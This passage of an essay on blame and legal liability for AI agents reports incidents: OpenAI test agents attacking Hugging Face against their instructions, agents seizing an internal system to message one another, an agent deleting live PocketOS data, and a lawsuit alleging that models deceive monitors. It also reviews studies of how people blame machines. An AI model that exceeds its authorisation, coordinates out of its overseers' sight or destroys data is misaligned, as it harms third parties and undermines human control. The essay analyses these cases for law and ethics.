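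In another case, an agent called KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. It then tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A had little chance of passing anyway and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining time but that going ahead was fairer, and it ended with "We'll honor." Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it kept its promise.

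Keshet denies that language models have commitments. Someone who disagreed with him would look for evidence like this, which includes a promise, a sacrifice, some reluctance and an appeal to fairness. However, the agent was also under pressure from others and may have been trained to cooperate with other agents. Telling whether the promise mattered would require a comparison in which KAM1196A came under the same pressure but had promised nothing.

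### Whether the agents did what they were told

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US regulator for consumer protection and competition. In September he said that AI agents are tools without wills and that they did what they were told. The second claim is separate from the first and much easier to check.

Ferguson's claim that the agents did what they were told is false, on any ordinary reading, in the case of Hugging Face. The instructions allowed one method and ruled out the rest, and an agent wrote during the attack that the user had authorised only the practice target. Ferguson might mean that OpenAI told the agents to pass a test and they tried to pass it. In that sense, a courier who drives through a crowd after his employer tells him to hurry has also done what he was told. The agents did get instructions to take part in the attack, but these came from other agents.

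The first claim is harder to assess because "will" could mean several things. The agents had a will if that means pursuing an aim by choosing among methods and giving up those that fail. If it means being able to stand back from an aim and reject it, nothing in the transcripts establishes that they had one. Johnson would agree with Ferguson that the agents had no wills, whatever the transcripts contained.

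In June, an OpenAI agent that was meant to be researching health spending got into an Australian government website. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that much of what looks like autonomy is agents filling in gaps that people leave in their instructions. Degioanni's description is more accurate than saying that the agents did as they were told, because people set the goal and provided the tools, while the agent worked out how to reach it.

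Ferguson's practical conclusion doesn't depend on his view of wills. The people who use agents are answerable for the damage if agents are tools, and may be answerable for releasing them if agents are more than tools.

### Ways to assign liability without deciding what the machine is

Criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent, and an AI system isn't a legal person. Courts also have no reason to ask whether an agent's conduct meets the voluntary-act rule, which concerns the movements of a human body. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that experts think liability is clear in some cases, but that courts haven't fully tested how existing laws apply, especially where knowledge and intent are hard to prove.

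Gervais and Nay have proposed that courts could treat a machine's conduct as intentional without making the machine a person. This might be useful when a rule covers only people who intentionally enter a computer system without permission. If an agent does this without any human knowing, the rule may apply to nobody. A court that could treat the entry as intentional could then hold the agent's owner liable, much as it can make an employer pay for a fraud that an employee committed in the course of the job.

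The Hugging Face transcripts would give such a court considerable evidence that the agents acted intentionally, since they made plans, divided up the work, noted that the target was out of bounds and changed their methods when something failed. The PocketOS deletion would be a weaker case because the agent meant to delete a volume but apparently not to destroy live data. It resembles Davidson's example of a man who deliberately spills his cup without knowing that it contains coffee. Calling either act intentional would not imply that the agents understood why it was wrong.

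A proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center takes the law on dogs and their owners as its model. Courts traditionally held an owner liable for a bite if the owner knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous, even if the owner wasn't careless at the time. Many American states, including California, now hold owners liable for a first bite as well. These rules take account of the dog's character without requiring courts to decide whether the dog is morally responsible.

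Under the traditional rule, MJ Rathbun's operator might have had an excuse for the first post, although the personality file gave him some warning. He would have had no excuse for a second one during the six days he left the agent running. The rule needs some adjustment for software because an agent's attack is evidence about every copy with the same weights, while a dog's bite is little evidence about other people's dogs. A developer who learned that one copy had destroyed its rival would be on notice about all of them.

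It can also be hard to say who the owner is. Hilbert (*PNAS*, 2026) looks for the layers of human choice behind an agent's actions. In the Matplotlib case, people trained the models, wrote OpenClaw and its standard personality file, adapted that file, told the agent to answer without asking, and left it running after the attack. Listing these choices helps identify everyone who could have prevented the harm. It can't show that the agent contributed nothing, because the same choices could also have led to a polite reply.

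### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta blamed a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and dismissed what he called science fiction fantasies about rogue AI.

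According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has reported to Bonta's office as one violation, the penalty could reach about $200,000 per defendant, so the orders would probably matter more.

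Neither claim depends on what the agents intended, but the complaint describes them in terms that would suit a human wrongdoer. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a passage about models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors". Bonta's case therefore relies on the agents having failed to follow instructions. He and Ferguson disagree about the facts, but both hold the people behind the agents responsible.

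OpenAI has said that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Even if that is true, whether OpenAI was careless depends on what it had reason to expect. Wijk and colleagues report that agents had gained control of an internal system in late June and were already using it to leave each other messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the weakness it had found, wiped the system and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents were using the system to communicate again the next day.

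This history makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble, although foreseeing that agents would misuse a company's own system is not quite the same as foreseeing an attack on another company. The history also makes the incident a poor example of a responsibility gap. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

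A court could find for California without deciding whether any of the 700 agents did wrong, because its judgment would concern what OpenAI knew, said and failed to do. A ruling for OpenAI wouldn't clear the agents either. The law can assign liability this way because liability requires a party that can pay or change how it works, and a company can do both whether or not its agents are moral agents.

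No ruling on OpenAI's conduct would show whether any of the agents understood why it shouldn't attack. Under a rule like California's on dog bites, a payment wouldn't even show that the developer had done anything wrong, because a developer that had tested its agent properly might still have to pay.

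## How people judge harm done by machines

A court can make a company pay for harm done by its machines without deciding whether they are moral agents, but jurors, customers and victims often form their own view of the machine. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of what leads people to see a robot, drone or AI system as a moral agent. Human-like behaviour seems to encourage this, and the machine's appearance may too. The observer's age and culture and the setting, such as a battlefield, may also matter.

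Few studies have measured perceived moral agency directly, because a scale for it is fairly new. Tok and colleagues therefore also count indirect signs of it, such as blame. But someone who swears at a printer is in a sense blaming it, without thinking that it could have acted for moral reasons.

The direct measure has a different problem, because its scoring partly favours one side of the dispute about design. HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024) describes two parts, one about morality and one about "dependency", which counts reliance on programming or other human control as an absence of agency. Fischer, for one, holds that Ernie is responsible even though Diana designed him. Someone who took that view of a machine might give it a low score for agency and still think it responsible.

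Tok and colleagues conclude that people attribute "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines. This could mean that most people see a little moral agency in a machine, or that some people see a lot and others see none. Both could produce the same average, and in several experiments people disagreed with one another.

### A robot that withheld a prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which then wrongly scored their performance in a scavenger hunt and refused to award them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 percent of the students said Robovie was at least partly to blame. With only 40 participants, the true figure for similar students could be anywhere from about half to nearly four fifths. Some students accused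 Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

Time reported that human operators in another room were controlling Robovie, so if anyone cheated the students, it was the operators. Most of the students blamed the robot, which shows that people can sincerely blame a machine that has decided nothing, at least when it talks to them and costs them money.

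### Different standards for machines

People don't always judge a machine by the standards they apply to a person. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, about an agent that could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human, and blamed the robot more for not making it. They generally thought the sacrifice was permissible for a human, but still blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing.

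A later study by the same group found that a robot's appearance affected how much people blamed it. Participants blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a person for refusing the sacrifice, but they blamed an AI in a box and a plainly mechanical robot more. The choice was the same in each case, so a theory that bases blame on an agent's capacities would need to explain why a humanlike appearance should matter.

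*AI in the Sky*, a 2019 study by Malle, Magar and Scheutz, suggests one reason people judge humans and machines by different standards. More than 80 percent of its participants thought that the agent in a military dilemma should launch a missile, whether it was a human pilot or a machine. But they blamed the pilot and the machine differently, apparently because they found it harder to see a machine as part of a social structure that could justify its decision. For example, a pilot can appeal to a chain of command, but people may not think of that excuse for a drone.

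These findings don't all hold up in other experiments. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated an AI's conduct as slightly less moral than a human's (53 compared with 62 out of 100), but it made no difference whether the agent had acted or done nothing. Ratings of wrongness didn't differ between the human and the AI. Some studies of driving find that people blame an automated driver more than a human one, while others find that they blame it less.

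People seem to hold machines less responsible than humans across many kinds of interaction, according to Zhou's (2025) review of 162 studies that compared how people respond to artificial agents and to other people in matched situations. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), even the AI system that people held most responsible for harm was rated about as responsible as a chimpanzee. Most people wouldn't put a chimpanzee on trial, so people can assign an agent some responsibility in a survey without considering it guilty.

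### Whether people think a machine knows what it is doing

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people blame machines because they attribute guilty states of mind to them. Each of the 513 American participants read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and knew about the pollution in half of the versions. The outcome also varied. In half of the versions a dry season left many people seriously ill, while in the rest heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

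What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on judgments of both wrongness and blame. Participants judged the act equally wrong whether a person, a company or a robot had done it, but in most versions they blamed the robot somewhat less. So people separate wrongness from blame, at least to some extent. They also separate both from the outcome, and judge that a person who knowingly pollutes the water does wrong even when rain prevents any harm.

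Stuart and Kneer tested whether participants meant literally that the robot knew, or meant it only in the way that a thermostat "wants" a warm room. They offered four wordings on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Participants were no more inclined to agree with the cautious wordings for the robot than for the person, which Stuart and Kneer take as evidence that people really do attribute knowledge to machines. However, participants rated each wording separately, so someone could agree with all four without having thought about what knowledge requires. And people who say that a chess program knows their queen is in danger may mean it literally, but only as a claim about what information the program uses.

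Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when there are victims, people want a human to answer for the harm, so they are less willing to settle for blaming the robot. If that is right, people are trying to close a responsibility gap of the kind that worried Matthias and Sparrow.

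The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the rest of the study. The fall in blame was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution ($p = 0.047$) and not significant when it didn't ($p = 0.078$). About 43 people read each version, so the effect needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

### Machines that follow orders and machines that choose

The coded, trained and reasoning agents come to attack in different ways, and some research on how people judge machines is relevant to these differences. Stuart and Kneer describe an experiment by van der Woerdt and Haselager in which people blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail through lack of effort than through lack of ability. They also describe one by Shank and DeSanti in which information about a system's algorithm made people attribute more of a mind to it and blame it more. This may seem surprising,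 since a reminder that a machine runs on an algorithm sounds like an excuse.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied what an AI system decided for itself. About 160 people each read one of three stories in which the AI makes money by hacking bank accounts, then rated the AI and its user separately for blame, from 0 to 100.

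| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the aim of making money and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the aim and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it decided for itself to rob the banks, but blame did not rise further when it also chose its own aim. Most participants apparently cared more about who decided on the robbery than about who chose the aim. This might surprise Gudmunsen and Keshet, who both care about whether an agent's aims are its own.

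The ratings may exaggerate how much people blame anyone. Participants gave users about 50 points even when the AI had chosen both the aim and the crime, which suggests that some participants gave a middling score to any party the question named. This may also partly explain the 47 points for the AI that only followed orders.

In a follow-up, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles: the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants then judged the human to be more of a cause, even when the human was only following the AI's orders. So they excused an AI for obeying, but not a person, which fits the common belief that people, unlike machines, can refuse an order. In another follow-up, mentioning the AI's developer made participants see the user as less of a cause, but it didn't do the same for the AI.

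The obedient AI in the first story is a little like the coded agent, though its orders came from a user rather than a programmer. The other two don't match the trained and reasoning agents, because Carro and Lagnado varied what the AI decided, not how it decided. For a closer test, researchers could keep the deletion, the harm and the owner's instructions the same, and tell one group that a programmer had written a rule, another that the agent had learned to attack through rewards, and a third that it had written out its reasons first. They should also ask participants what else they think the machine could have done. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* suggests that people may think an AI can only follow its programming, and condemn it more strongly for that reason. If so, people who judge the coded agent harshly might dislike leaving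 such decisions to machines, rather than believe the agent is guilty.

### Where a jury's blame goes

Jurors don't have to agree with officials such as Ferguson, who may insist that agents are only tools. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, including a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. They first taught participants that legal fault involves a lack of care that contributed to a foreseeable harm. Even so, 36 percent gave the AI system itself some of the fault.

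The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In between 27 and 73 percent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user instead of moving all of it to the company.

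This can be very expensive for the victim. Suppose a juror gives 40 percent of the fault to the victim, 30 to the company, 5 to the user and 25 to the AI. If the juror then removes the AI and scales up the other shares in proportion, the victim's share becomes

$$\frac{40}{40 + 30 + 5} \approx 53\%$$

In some American states, a victim who bears at least half the fault recovers nothing, even on a loss of $100,000. If the juror had moved the AI's whole share to the company, the victim would have stayed at 40 percent of the fault and could have recovered $60,000.

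Nguyen and colleagues suggest that someone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care should be liable for everything the victim is entitled to, even if others share the fault. This would help victims when a user with no money is blamed, but on its own it wouldn't help when the victim is blamed, because courts first subtract the victim's share of the fault from the damages.

Legal fault, unlike moral blame, has to add up to 100 percent, so a juror who thinks an agent and its developer are both fully to blame for a deletion can't record that view on the verdict form.

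The participants rarely changed their assignment of fault enough to cross one of these legal thresholds after learning about the money at stake. Those who did gave a new argument for the change and didn't mention the rule or the money. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, they may not have known what influenced them, or they may have known and preferred not to say.

### Quick decisions

People also judge how somebody came to do wrong. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate decided only after long deliberation. Participants thought Justin had the worse character if both men kept the money, and the better character if both handed the wallet in.

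In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a poor mother whose rich employer offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son. She suspects that his interest in the boy isn't innocent. Students who read that she accepted in three seconds judged her more harshly than those who read that she took three days. When she refused, students judged her only slightly more favourably for deciding quickly, and that difference might have been due to chance.

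Critcher and colleagues explain these results as a chain of inferences. A quick decision suggests that the person was certain, and certainty suggests that they had no strong motive to decide otherwise. Someone who accepts at once seems to have wanted the money and hardly cared about the child. Participants didn't simply think the quick deciders had been rash. In the first experiment, they thought Justin had been calmer than Nate.

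In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, by contrast, people blamed a hospital director who let a sick child die to save money more when the director had thought about it for longer. Critcher and colleagues repeated the study with 181 students and the same description of the decision, but these students judged the quick director more harshly, at 4.15 compared with 3.39 for the slow one on a nine-point scale.

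These experiments were about people, and the inference might not hold for a machine. Observers who see a program delete its rival instantly may think it was following a fixed rule, and so have no reason to infer a bad motive. Speed would then make them blame it less. The reasoning agent might seem worse because it wrote three pages about its rival's value and then deleted the rival anyway. But observers might also treat the machine like Justin and decide that it didn't care because it didn't hesitate.

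Speed is poor evidence of a machine's motives. A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each token, whether one option is far ahead or two are nearly tied. If the lead of "attack" over "share" in the earlier calculation rose from 1 to 5, the agent would attack over 99 percent of the time, but it would choose no faster. A new chip could halve the time it took without changing its disposition. The length of its written reasoning might be better evidence of conflict, if the reasoning affected the choice. The nine seconds in the PocketOS headlines are even weaker evidence than choice speed, since they measure how long the deletion took, not how long the agent considered it.

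Researchers could test how observers interpret speed by describing the same deletion, carried out by either a person or an AI agent, after either three seconds or three hours. If people read speed as certainty in a person and as programming in a machine, they should blame the person more for a quick deletion than a slow one, and the agent less. Researchers would also need to ask observers directly about motives and programming, because blame could fall for other reasons.

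### Whether people could be wrong about blame

Studies like these show how people assign blame, but they don't show that a machine deserves it. The findings are useful to people who write jury instructions or design robots, and they are evidence about what ordinary people mean by "blame".

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle. Nearly all the students described the shapes as living things with aims, and many saw a bully chasing a couple. The shapes had no aims, so the fact that people see intentions in something isn't good evidence that it has them. The same applies to the robot Robovie, which appeared dishonest in a case where someone lost real money.

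Blaming a machine in a survey also does very little harm. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* points out that wrongly accusing a person risks harming someone innocent, whereas an AI system doesn't suffer such harm. People may therefore be less careful about whether the machine deserves the blame, especially if blaming it takes the blame off themselves.

Some philosophers deny that there is an independent fact about responsibility that people's practices could get right or wrong. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson argued against looking for a justification of blame outside the whole system of resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. On one reading, to be responsible just is to be an appropriate target of these attitudes. Mark Coeckelbergh went further in a 2009 paper on the "virtual" moral agency of machines. He argued that people never have direct access to each other's minds and have to go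 by appearances, so how a robot appears to people should matter more than what is inside it. If he is right, it is a mistake to dismiss the students' reactions to Robovie because the robot lacked some hidden property.

This view has some merit. Nobody checks whether a neighbour is conscious before resenting him, and there may be no test of desert that is completely independent of how people treat each other. But people revise their blame when they learn more, which suggests that they don't treat appearances as decisive. The students who accused Robovie of cheating were reacting to how it appeared, but they would presumably have redirected their anger if someone had shown them the operators in the next room.

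Strawson's own account leaves room for such corrections. People stop resenting someone who trod on their hand once they learn that somebody pushed him, and they treat a small child as someone to teach or manage rather than as a wrongdoer. These excuses and exemptions are part of the practice of blaming, so people can use them to reject some of its results. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow executed for killing a child. Trying animals was a social practice too, but hardly anyone now thinks that it made the sow guilty.

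*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) quotes the philosopher Trystan Goetze, who writes that blame without a responsible subject is "merely shouting into the void". A defender of a practice-based account of responsibility can reply that a language-model agent answers blame, apologises and may change what it does. On Strawson's account, those responses matter only if the agent can take part in the practice of holding one another responsible, which involves understanding a complaint and treating it as a reason. So even if social practice partly makes agents responsible, people have to find out what the agent can do before they know whether to resent it or merely repair it.

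*Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) discusses a more practical proposal, which it calls functionalist. People should treat some AI systems as moral agents, on this view, because doing so benefits those the systems affect. The humans causally accountable for a system's conduct would take the blame or praise, and might face sanctions, even if they did not intend what it did. Ordinary judgments fit this view closely in the paper's analysis of earlier experiments. This approach may protect the owner of the destroyed program well. But the sanctions would fall on people, much as they do when a dog bites someone, and the survivor would count as a moral agent because the label is useful, even if it could not have understood why it should have spared its copy.
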